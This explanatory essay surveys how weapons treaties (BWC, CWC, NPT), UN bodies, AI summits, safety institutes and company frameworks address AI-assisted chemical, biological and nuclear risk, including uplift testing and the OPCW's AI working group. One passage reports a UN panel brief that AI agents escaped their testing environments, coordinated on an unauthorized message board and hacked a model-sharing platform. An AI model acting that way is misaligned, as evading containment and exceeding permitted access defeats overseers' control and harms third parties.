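# Disarmament diplomacy and international AI governance on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk

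## The weapons treaties, the AI governance bodies and what each does

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. States have been making treaties against them since 1925, when the Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The diplomats who run those treaties today work mainly in Geneva, The Hague, Vienna and New York. Since 2023, a second set of institutions has formed to deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Both sets of institutions now face the risk that an AI system might help a government, a terrorist group or one determined person make such a weapon, and that AI might become part of the systems leaders use to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues,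 2025), a collection of briefs first prepared for European Union seminars, covers chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear decision-making in separate chapters, and the institutions are divided in much the same way.

### What the treaties forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological or toxin weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else obtain them. It has 189 member states, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) followed in 1993 and has 193 members. It bans the same activities for chemical weapons, bans their use outright, and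 requires members to destroy old stocks and the plants that made them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most states from having nuclear weapons but leaves five recognized nuclear powers with theirs. The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna carries out inspections under the treaty. No treaty specifically covers radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

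The BWC and the CWC both define their bans by purpose rather than by a list of substances, an approach lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. Article I of the BWC, printed in full in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' introduction, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if their types and quantities have no peaceful justification. Similarly, under the CWC text on Likumi.lv, Latvia's legislation portal, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and amounts that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but a chemical weapon in an artillery shell. The CWC does list chemicals in schedules, but these determine what states must declare and what inspectors check, not the limits of the ban.

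The drafters chose this wording so that the treaties would still cover weapons made possible by new science, and it applies to AI without amendment. A government that used an AI model to design a toxin for hostile purposes would be developing a biological weapon, even if the toxin were new. Similarly, the CWC's definition, which the University of Oslo reproduces, covers every toxic chemical regardless of how it was made.

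The criterion is limited because it governs what someone does with a tool and places few limits on the tool itself. A general-purpose model that can discuss virology is neither an agent nor a toxin, and a company that trains it to write software and answer students' questions has no hostile purpose. Intent is also hard to verify from outside, since a laboratory or data center looks much the same whatever its owners mean to do with the results.

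The treaties bind states, which must then pass laws to bind companies and individuals. Article IV of the BWC requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The CWC more specifically requires each member to make the banned acts a crime for persons and companies, and to designate a national authority to deal with the treaty organization. India's implementing law is typical. According to its statement of purposes, on the legal database Indian Kanoon, the law provides for a national authority to collect data and coordinate inspections, and requires people whose work falls under the convention to register.

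BWC members have no equivalent duty to set up such an authority, as UNODA points out, and practice varies a good deal. Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention* that a large share of countries have no national oversight of dual-use research, which is research open to both peaceful and hostile use. So whether an AI developer has any legal duty in this area depends on where it operates and whether legislators there considered software. Most implementing laws were written when the obvious subjects were laboratories, factories and traders.

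### Inspectors in The Hague, a small office in Geneva

The two conventions impose similar bans, but the institutions supporting them are very unequal. The CWC has a standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with a staff of roughly 500. Its members declare their relevant chemicals and plants, and its inspectors visit to check the declarations. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member state, though none did so in the treaty's first quarter-century. The OPCW's budget decision (2025) sets spending of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and provides for 210 inspections of industrial sites that year. The provisional figures for 2027 are €82.0 million and 241 inspections. The decision also calls on 32 members to pay their arrears.

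The BWC has an Implementation Support Unit but no organization or inspectors of its own. Member states created the unit in 2006, and it sits in the Geneva branch of UNODA. It prepares meetings, keeps a database of offers and requests for assistance, and collects the reports on laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants that members are supposed to exchange each year. Only a little over half of them do so regularly. In 2022 members increased the unit's staff from three to four. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officers and an intern from the unit in the meeting's secretariat. UNODA gave the convention's annual budget in 2024 as just over $2.1 million, about a fortieth of the OPCW's, and nearly two-thirds of members pay less than $1,000 a year towards it.

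States tried to close the gap by negotiating a legally binding protocol with verification measures, but they failed to agree on one in 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. More recently, according to CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports from the meetings, the United States suggested a lean BWC organization at about half the OPCW's annual cost, which would still be about twenty times what the convention spends now.

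The conventions also make decisions differently, which may matter more than the money. OPCW members seek consensus first but can vote if that fails, with a two-thirds majority required for matters of substance. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the organization identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. BWC meetings require consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The annual meeting in December 2025 was scheduled for three days, but members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure and adopted their closing report on the first day.

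A working group on strengthening the BWC has had the same difficulty with a larger task. Since 2023 it has been drafting recommendations on seven subjects, including verification and scientific developments, for the review conference due in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recorded that by the second day of the August 2026 session delegates had provisionally agreed about 90 per cent of the text. No state has to stand by any paragraph until every state accepts the whole text. Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions, and in August the United States stood alone on several points. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, counted five negotiating days left after that session, which fall on 7–11 December 2026.

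One item in the draft bears directly on AI because it would create a mechanism to review scientific developments and advise BWC members on them. The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, opened the August session by citing reports of AI systems designing viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' understanding of how to govern them. The OPCW has a scientific advisory board, but the BWC has never had a standing body of that kind, and nobody in its own structure has the job of assessing these capabilities.

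### Who does what at the United Nations

Around the treaties stand several UN bodies with overlapping names and quite different powers.

The First Committee handles disarmament and international security for the General Assembly. All 193 UN members sit on it. It meets every autumn and sends draft resolutions to the full Assembly, which can only recommend action. Governments also use it to propose ideas. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that the United States used the 2025 session to invite others to join an AI-based initiative for monitoring compliance with the BWC.

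The Security Council has 15 members, five of them with a veto, and it can make decisions that bind every state. The BWC directs complaints about a suspected breach by another member to the Council. This is the convention's only route to a formal investigation, so any of the five can veto an inquiry. The Council's Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to keep WMD from terrorists and other non-state actors. The Secretary-General has a separate power to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, drawing on a roster of outside experts and laboratories. This power does not cover suspected development.

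Three smaller bodies supply staff work and research:

- UNODA, the Office for Disarmament Affairs, is a department of the UN secretariat. It services the disarmament meetings and houses the BWC support unit.
- UNIDIR, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, is an autonomous institute in Geneva that studies disarmament questions and briefs diplomats on them.
- UNICRI, the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute in Turin, looks at misuse by criminals and terrorists.

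All three attended the BWC meeting of December 2025. None can inspect a laboratory, test an AI model or oblige a government to do anything.

### The AI side

AI governance has no counterpart to the BWC or CWC. Its most visible diplomatic forum is a series of summits that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a joint declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The summit declarations carry political weight but are not legally binding. Companies also attend and make their own promises, which almost never happens in disarmament.

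The first summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks by a large group of experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The report does not make policy recommendations.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. They are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024, ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union but not China, launched a network of such bodies. The institutes employ people who know how to question a model closely, and some institutes have tested models before release. Their access has depended largely on agreements with the developers, which are much weaker than an OPCW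 inspector's right of entry.

AI developers also set their own rules. Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Under a typical framework, the company defines a dangerous level of capability, such as being able to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches that level, or the company cannot rule out that it has, stronger protections against misuse and theft must be in place before the model is used. The company also runs most of the tests, judges the results and can later rewrite the framework.

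The tests in the second step are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, in this case whether it could help with weapons. Some are sets of questions with known answers. In others, specialists probe the model for days, or volunteers attempt a task with and without the model. Developers usually publish only summaries, because the details of a weapons test could help someone make a weapon. A BWC delegate who wants to know what a new model can do therefore has little information beyond the developer's own account and whatever an institute chooses to release.

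The evaluators most want to measure uplift, the added ability that an AI system gives someone attempting a harmful task, compared with other available tools. As a harmless example, suppose 100 people who have never built a bicycle wheel try to make one from a rim, a hub and spokes, using manuals and a search engine, and 40 succeed. If another 100 beginners get the same help plus an AI model and 55 succeed, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

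A model could score full marks in a written exam on wheel-building and still provide no uplift, because the manuals were already good enough or because beginners lack a feel for spoke tension, which no text conveys. Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. It shrinks if the first group may use last year's AI model, even though beginners with the new model build just as many wheels as before. Much of the disagreement over AI and weapons is about how well test scores predict practical success and which baseline is right.

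The treaty bodies have legal authority over states but no means of examining AI models, while the institutes and companies that can examine them have no role under any weapons treaty. There are four competing views on who should fill this gap. The first is that the danger affects every country, so every country should help write the rules, in a universal framework under the United Nations. Defenders of the existing treaties reply that the bans already cover AI-assisted weapons and that the BWC and the OPCW need the means to apply them. A third camp would rely on summits, voluntary commitments and model testing, because the people who build and test the models are the ones who can see the danger early. The fourth view is that only the few governments with power over the leading developers can control the risk, through national law and direct deals with one another.

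## The case for a universal framework under the United Nations

People who want a universal framework under the United Nations point out that most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate and no institute able to test a model, and that until recently they had no seat at the meetings where other governments discussed the rules. Yet an attack that AI made easier could kill their citizens as readily as anyone else's. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, said in November 2026 that a couple of places may develop the models but "the risk can travel anywhere", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). His point applies at least as well to a contagious pathogen, though he was speaking of AI risks in general and his example was cybersecurity, where high-income countries have 500 incident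 response teams and low-income countries have six.

Secretary-General António Guterres, the view's most prominent advocate, insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world has a seat, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also conceded that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for a shift of power from states to a few companies. He therefore wants to reform the UN as well as give it a larger role.

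Legitimacy also matters for enforcement. In October 2023 Guterres set up the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts serving in a personal capacity. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, argues that any red line for AI will be enforceable only if countries everywhere accept it and someone monitors compliance. Otherwise the forbidden work can move elsewhere. The weapons treaties rely on much the same reasoning, which is why their supporters care so much about the few states that have not joined.

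China also wants the UN at the center, but with different emphases. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for talks within the UN framework on an international institution for AI, a greater say for developing countries and joint work against terrorist misuse. It also objected to exclusive blocs and technological barriers, which plainly include American limits on chip exports. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposed a "United Nations-centered" safety framework.

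Guterres and China agree that a few rich countries should not write the rules for AI alone. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) reported that he made this argument at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He puts more weight on human rights and independent oversight of companies, while China stresses sovereignty and access to technology. China has also not relied on the UN alone, since Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai.

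### What the Advisory Body proposed in 2024

For its best-known finding, the Advisory Body counted how many countries had joined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none. These included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group. The figures predate the Paris and New Delhi summits, so the number of countries that have joined none is probably lower now.

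The Body made seven recommendations. The two that mattered most in practice were a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It also proposed a standards exchange, a network for training and computing capacity, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. The office was to focus on civilian applications.

Weapons of mass destruction are a small part of this scheme. The Body's table of risks lists AI's "interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems" as one example under the health and safety of individuals, alongside loneliness, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. In a separate box on security, the Body deals mostly with autonomous weapons but also urges states to keep powerful AI systems away from criminal and terrorist groups. Of the 348 AI experts the Body had polled, 72 per cent were concerned or very concerned about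 malicious use by non-state actors. The question gave crime and terrorism as examples and did not mention any particular weapon.

The report returns to the weapons treaties in its discussion of institutions, using them as precedents. The Body traced the control of dual-use chemicals from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the CWC, and cited the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board as an example of continuing scientific assessment. It suggested that a future AI agency could learn from both the OPCW and the BWC. This treats the treaty bodies as models for a new agency, not as bodies that would work on AI themselves.

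People most often propose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the model. Under its founding bargain, states would share the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees against further weapons use. The Body considered a similar agency for AI and declined to recommend one for the time being, partly because the technologies differ. Nuclear energy depends on well-defined processes and specific materials, many of them under state control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. AI is a loose term for many things, companies hold much of the most powerful capability, and weaponized AI is unlikely to be expensive or hard to hide.

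Member states also had little interest in an expensive new organization. After consulting governments and others, the Body concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Those consulted pointed out that such powers would first need treaty obligations to enforce, and none existed.

The technical argument is weaker for the newest models than for AI as a whole. Training a frontier model takes very large data centers, which an inspector could find. The Body itself noted that the cost of a given AI system falls over time even as the cost of the most advanced systems rises. For weapons misuse, though, the falling cost may matter more. Someone seeking help with a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough, and such a model becomes cheaper and easier to obtain every year. An agency that watched the largest data centers could give early warning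 of a new capability without being able to contain it afterwards.

The Body left room for a stronger institution later. Its examples of developments that might justify one were AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. The list did not include a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon, but it was only illustrative. The functions the Body sketched for a possible agency included monitoring AI systems that might threaten international peace and security. It also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for the threat to emerge.

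### The Pact for the Future keeps the subjects apart

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future at a UN summit in September 2024. It covers both weapons of mass destruction and AI governance, but in different places. The chapter on peace and security deals with nuclear disarmament in Action 25. In Action 26, states promise to pursue a world free of chemical and biological weapons, to strengthen the BWC and to keep such weapons from non-state actors. Action 27, on new technologies, calls for progress on lethal autonomous weapons and continued assessment of the risks of military AI.

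The main provisions on AI governance are in an annex to the Pact, the Global Digital Compact. The Compact calls for the scientific panel and global dialogue that the Advisory Body had recommended, and for help to countries that lack computing power and expertise. Its chapter on AI does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Different pairs of countries led the negotiations, Germany and Namibia for the Pact and Sweden and Zambia for the Compact, so the separation of the two subjects is not surprising. Neither text is legally binding.

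A government that wanted to raise the issue of AI-assisted biological weapons could cite Action 26 on biological weapons and the Compact on AI, but no passage in either assigns responsibility for the combined problem.

### A panel and a dialogue for civilian AI

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in an August 2025 resolution, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. The Panel has 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. The Dialogue is for all 193 member states, with sessions in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

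When Guterres opened the Geneva session, he said, "The Global Dialogue is about civilian AI," but immediately added that AI is not confined to civilian uses (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The General Assembly's launch event in September 2025 had already left military questions aside, a day after the Security Council debated them, as Klare (2025) reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Panel, which supplies the Dialogue with evidence, likewise dealt in its 2026 publications with AI systems that companies build and sell.

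This division affects WMD risks in different ways. A terrorist who seeks help from a commercial chatbot is misusing a civilian product, so the Panel and the Dialogue can reasonably take up the case. AI in nuclear command is a military matter and falls outside their scope. A government that uses a commercial model in a secret biological weapons program is harder to classify, because the model is civilian, the laboratory may look civilian, and only the purpose is military. That purpose is why the BWC bans the program, but it also gives a forum limited to civilian AI a reason not to address it.

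The exclusion probably also made the two bodies possible. Governments with large military AI programs can join a discussion of testing and standards that leaves those programs out. A broader mandate might have attracted fewer of these governments, or none of the important ones.

The Panel has been able to examine misuse, and it has acknowledged the danger in general terms. In June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a timeline from the UN's regional information center (UNRIC). Its co-chairs presented their first report to the Dialogue on 6 July. Guterres drew three warnings from the report, about the speed of AI development, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and the spread of convincing falsehoods.

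The Panel's shorter briefs went into more detail on other subjects. A September brief described how a group of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, summarized that account. A November brief covered countries' ability to test AI in their own languages, since models can perform worse and be less safe in many of them. This is indirectly relevant to weapons misuse, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

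The organizers of the two-day Geneva session did not intend it to produce a treaty, GDN Online reported. By Guterres's count, 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, which is close to the Advisory Body's figure of 118. The Dialogue therefore delivered the representation its supporters had promised.

Its value for reducing WMD risk is less clear. Guterres asked governments for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, which could include tests of how much a system would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. His most specific proposal was a child safety pledge, under which companies would prove a system safe before children could use it. The only weapons he discussed were autonomous ones. He mentioned nuclear energy once, as a technology people trust because governments held its makers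 to account.

### The call from Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. There Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI risk management framework. He wanted them to develop it within a year and to back it with independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). According to allAfrica, the framework would include:

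- safety measures, standards and testing methods that countries hold in common
- a minimum level of transparency
- outside evaluators and overseers for advanced models
- help for countries that lack the means to apply these measures

Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Gill said countries could use the proposal to build their own safety institutions, and that it was neither a treaty nor regulation. No item on the list refers to a weapon. The organizers had left military uses off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome, although the summit issued a call for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

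A day later Guterres repeated the proposal to the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech he spoke of AI amplifying risks in the life sciences and called its possible integration with nuclear command "a recipe for catastrophe". The reported proposal does not connect the framework to these dangers; it does not, for example, list biological weapons among the risks that every frontier model should be tested for.

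There is demand for some kind of international action. The Center on International Cooperation noted that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had backed a call from Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. But a call by the Secretary-General does not oblige anyone to negotiate. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office for almost all of the one-year period.

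### Speed and access

Critics say that universal bodies are too slow and too far from the technology. The record so far supports them on speed. Twenty-two months passed between the Advisory Body's final report and the first working session of the Dialogue it had recommended. The Body had predicted that its own survey of governance arrangements would be out of date within months. Creating a panel and holding a meeting were also the easier steps, since neither required any government or company to give anything up.

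Access is the more serious problem for WMD risk. To judge biological uplift usefully, specialists need to question a model at length, preferably before its release and with some safeguards switched off. The Panel has no right to demand this from a developer. Its September brief on the escaped agents came about two months after the event, which is quick for the UN but too late to prevent anything. The United States, home to several of the leading developers, rejects global governance of AI, so it is unlikely to help the Panel get this access.

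Guterres has answered by criticizing the faster alternatives. In September 2026 he said that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" will not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A company can act in a week, but its competitors need not follow and outsiders may be unable to check what it did. Gill describes the framework as non-binding, which partly answers the concern about speed, since governments can agree on such a text without waiting years for parliaments to ratify it.

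On access, supporters suggest using existing expertise outside the UN. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which the Dialogue would develop with the Panel and national regulators. The framework would contain shared risk categories, thresholds for disclosure and minimum transparency requirements. The UN would provide this common standard without needing its own laboratories, so that a ministry in Nairobi would interpret a British institute's result the same way the institute does.

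Supporters also see leverage in the number of countries involved. The Advisory Body pointed to civil aviation, where governments and industry write common safety standards and countries can deny market access to those who fail to meet them. At Bridgetown, Mottley argued that AI services should be sold only if the buyer can shut them off. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety launched in November 2026, before they could enter a market.

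This could work reasonably well on companies that sell access to their models and want customers everywhere. It would do much less about a model that anyone can download, because governments can refuse to let an aircraft land but have no similar control over a copied file. Common testing for weapons risks is also difficult because the questions and results can themselves be hazardous, and a body of 193 members would struggle to keep them confidential. Governments could perhaps share the risk categories and final judgments while leaving the tests to a few institutes, but most countries would then have to trust evaluators they had not chosen.

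A framework light enough to finish in a year would be voluntary, like the company promises that Guterres considers inadequate. It would differ from them by including the independent oversight he has asked for, but neither he nor the member states have yet settled who would carry it out or what would make developers open their models to the overseers.

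## The case for working through the existing weapons treaties

Defenders of the weapons treaties see no need to wait for a new framework. The BWC and the CWC already prohibit biological and chemical weapons designed with AI, including any that a government develops in secret. The UN's forums for civilian AI could decline to discuss such secret programmes. Nearly every state has joined both treaties. Comoros and Kiribati joined the BWC in 2025, bringing it to 190 members by SIPRI's count. On this view, the remaining task is to tell the bodies that oversee the treaties what AI can do, and to give them the staff and tools to respond.

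UN disarmament officials, the OPCW's secretariat and many researchers who advise them hold some version of this view. "We need to adapt the existing nonproliferation and disarmament regime," said Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, at an event on the sidelines of a First Committee meeting, according to GovConExec's *Disarmament Organizations List Benefits, Concerns Over Access to AI, Other Emerging Technologies*. At the same event, Hong Li of the OPCW warned that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could enable bad actors to make chemical weapons on their own.

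### Whether the definition needs changing

Two papers that NTI published in November 2025 disagree about whether the BWC's wording is still adequate. *Redefining Biological Weapons*, an entry in a competition for young biosecurity specialists, argues that AI and synthetic biology are outpacing the definition and leaving an "accountability vacuum". It proposes extending the convention to cover harm to infrastructure and threats that combine cyberattacks with biology.

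*The INTENT Framework* (2025), by contrast, argues that the treaty's definition can adapt to any technology because it depends on intent. The paper sees the treaty's weakness as the lack of a verification system, which makes malicious intent hard to prove. It therefore proposes indicators covering technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency.

*The INTENT Framework* is more persuasive on AI-designed pathogens and toxins, which the existing text of the BWC plainly covers. A cyberattack that shuts down a vaccine plant is a harder case, since it may involve no biological agent. But amending the text could leave two versions of the convention in force for years, because under Article XI an amendment binds only the members that accept it.

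AI also makes compliance harder to verify. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes lists of dangerous pathogens and facility inspections as increasingly inadequate. A list can only name organisms that someone has already thought of, and design work done on a computer leaves little for inspectors to find.

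### The OPCW's working group on AI

The OPCW has done more than any other treaty body to work out what AI means for its convention. Its Scientific Advisory Board discussed AI at a workshop in 2017 and covered it in part of a section of its 2018 report. In April 2024 the OPCW's Director-General met ten outside experts. IBM, Google DeepMind and the consultancy Accenture took part, according to a statement by the AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with AI and existential risk. That October, the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat, which the OPCW (2024) called the first global conference on AI's role in implementing the CWC. It drew 190 participants from 46 member states.

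An AI Research Challenge supported four projects during 2025. A Dutch institute worked on automatically identifying chemicals on the treaty's lists, and a British defense laboratory worked on comparing samples of chemical agents. The Korea Military Academy built up data to improve detection and help inspectors prepare for dangerous sites. The work was meant to help the OPCW do its existing job better.

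The most thorough work is the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of a temporary working group that ran throughout 2025. The group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from universities, the advisory board, and chemical and technology companies. One member worked for Google DeepMind. The group met three times in person, held regular online meetings and heard 26 presentations, ten of them by members. Four subgroups then reviewed chemical synthesis and laboratory automation, data handling, prediction and sensors, and training.

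The United States and the European Union helped pay for the group, and China hosted its second meeting, an unusual combination in AI diplomacy. China and the OPCW also ran a four-day workshop in Shanghai that June, according to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025). The group also used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help combine members' contributions into draft text, which the experts then reviewed.

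The group was asked to review current and near-term capabilities, and it set aside more speculative ones. It found that AI was already changing the parts of chemistry that matter most to the treaty. Software can suggest ways to make a compound and predict its properties, including its toxicity. This helps drug companies and could help the OPCW anticipate new threats, but it could also reduce the time and expertise needed to develop a harmful chemical.

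Automated laboratories also worried the group. A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, and a self-driving laboratory uses AI to choose its next experiment. The group cited a survey by the research organization RAND that identified 15 organizations offering cloud laboratories.

Authorities have traditionally watched for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment. A customer who never handles either would not leave those signs, so the laboratory's own checks on customers and their orders matter more. The group noted that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, which gives the OPCW some time to prepare.

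The group made 16 recommendations, and half of them concern the OPCW's own verification tools, staff and training. The most practical is a system that would translate the declarations member states submit about their chemicals and plants, extract the data and store everything in a searchable form. An expert could correct and approve each record. The group also wanted the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, train inspectors in simulated plants and build a secure chatbot with no connection to outside networks.

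Other recommendations deal more directly with misuse. The OPCW would:

- keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check
- build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals
- draw up warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, for national authorities to watch for
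- teach member states about AI's capabilities and pair countries that have AI expertise with countries that are still developing it

The list of companies covers specialized chemistry software but does not clearly include general-purpose chatbots, even though the group named large language models among the tools that people could misuse. Another recommendation is for the OPCW to use AI to explore unfamiliar chemical threats, including those involving unlisted chemicals. This could help inspectors prepare, but the results would be dangerous if malicious actors obtained them.

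According to its slides, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the OPCW group also made a purely scientific and technical assessment and left political considerations to the Director-General and the member states. They would have to decide, for example, whether to ask AI companies for the results of their tests for chemical weapons risk.

They would also have to find the money while the OPCW expects a slightly smaller budget. Koblentz (2026) reported in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. That funding is separate from spending on the OPCW's AI work, but the halt is a poor sign for an organization that relied on American money for its AI study.

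### Briefings for BWC members

The BWC has no scientific advisers of its own to set up such a study, so outside researchers do much of the work of informing its members. According to UNIDIR (2026), its Science and Technology Watchtower aims to identify new technologies and analyze their risks and opportunities for disarmament. The project runs online briefings with the BWC support unit at UNODA.

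The 90-minute briefing on frontier AI took place on 5 February 2026. Its speakers came from the European Union's AI Office, the University of Cambridge and two AI safety organizations, the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI. An officer from the BWC support unit moderated. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), the organizers asked for concrete problems and practical ways forward. They also hoped to contribute to the BWC working group's talks on science and technology. The speakers discussed how risk-based regulation, early oversight and international cooperation could reduce the danger without holding back peaceful biology.

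This is a sensible way to reach diplomats who follow many other subjects, but none of the four speakers worked for a company that builds frontier models. Someone from the AI Office can explain what European law requires of developers, but delegates also need to hear from people who have tested the latest models for biological risks and can answer questions about the results.

UNIDIR held further dialogues during 2026 on how science could strengthen the convention, with topics ranging from scientific advice to practical tools (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*). In late November, Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover the full range of threats, including AI-enabled risks and attacks on agriculture and on military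 equipment and supplies. This is a good reason to keep the BWC at the center, because a forum that deals only with AI might test whether a model helps someone infect people but not whether it helps them attack crops or livestock.

UNIDIR's larger AI program deals with military uses, which can extend to nuclear decision-making. The institute has a center of excellence on AI, peace and security, holds a global conference on the subject and has a project on responsible behavior by companies that supply military AI. It also runs a roundtable on AI, security and ethics, which it started with Microsoft. It therefore has contacts in the technology industry, but it made them through work on armed forces' use of AI rather than terrorists' use of chatbots.

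UNODA has tried to reach future AI developers through education. Besides taking part in the BWC briefings, it worked with SIPRI from 2023 on an EU-funded program that taught young AI specialists how others might misuse civilian research. Such training may make engineers more likely to recognize a problem at work, but it gives UNODA no way to learn about the problem unless their employer chooses to share it.

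UNICRI treats the subject as a problem of crime and terrorism. *Algorithms and Terrorism*, which it published with the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre in 2021, surveyed ways that terrorists might use AI. Most involved cyberattacks, drones, fundraising or propaganda, and biological weapons were a more distant possibility. The study found no clear evidence that terrorist groups were using AI directly. It came out before ChatGPT and is too old to show what current models can do.

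UNICRI also supports a European Union program that helps more than 60 countries prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Through this work, it has contact with the police, health and customs officials who would respond to an attack. They are the people who would most need the OPCW group's warning signs of AI misuse, once those exist.

### AI as an aid to the biological weapons ban

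AI could also help governments enforce the BWC. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI study from March 2026 (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley), examines practical uses of AI and of distributed ledgers, which are shared digital records that reveal tampering. It covers tools already in use, trials by regulators and similar systems in other fields, and focuses on the routine work of maintaining the ban, especially laboratory oversight, export controls and reporting.

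Modern laboratories produce large digital records of their stocks, their equipment and who enters which room. Inspectors visit only occasionally and often have to compare these records by hand across several systems. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several national regulators postponed many inspections. Drug manufacturers already use AI to spot anomalies in similar data. A biosafety regulator could do the same and learn between visits that, for example, a laboratory's freezer inventory does not match its access log.

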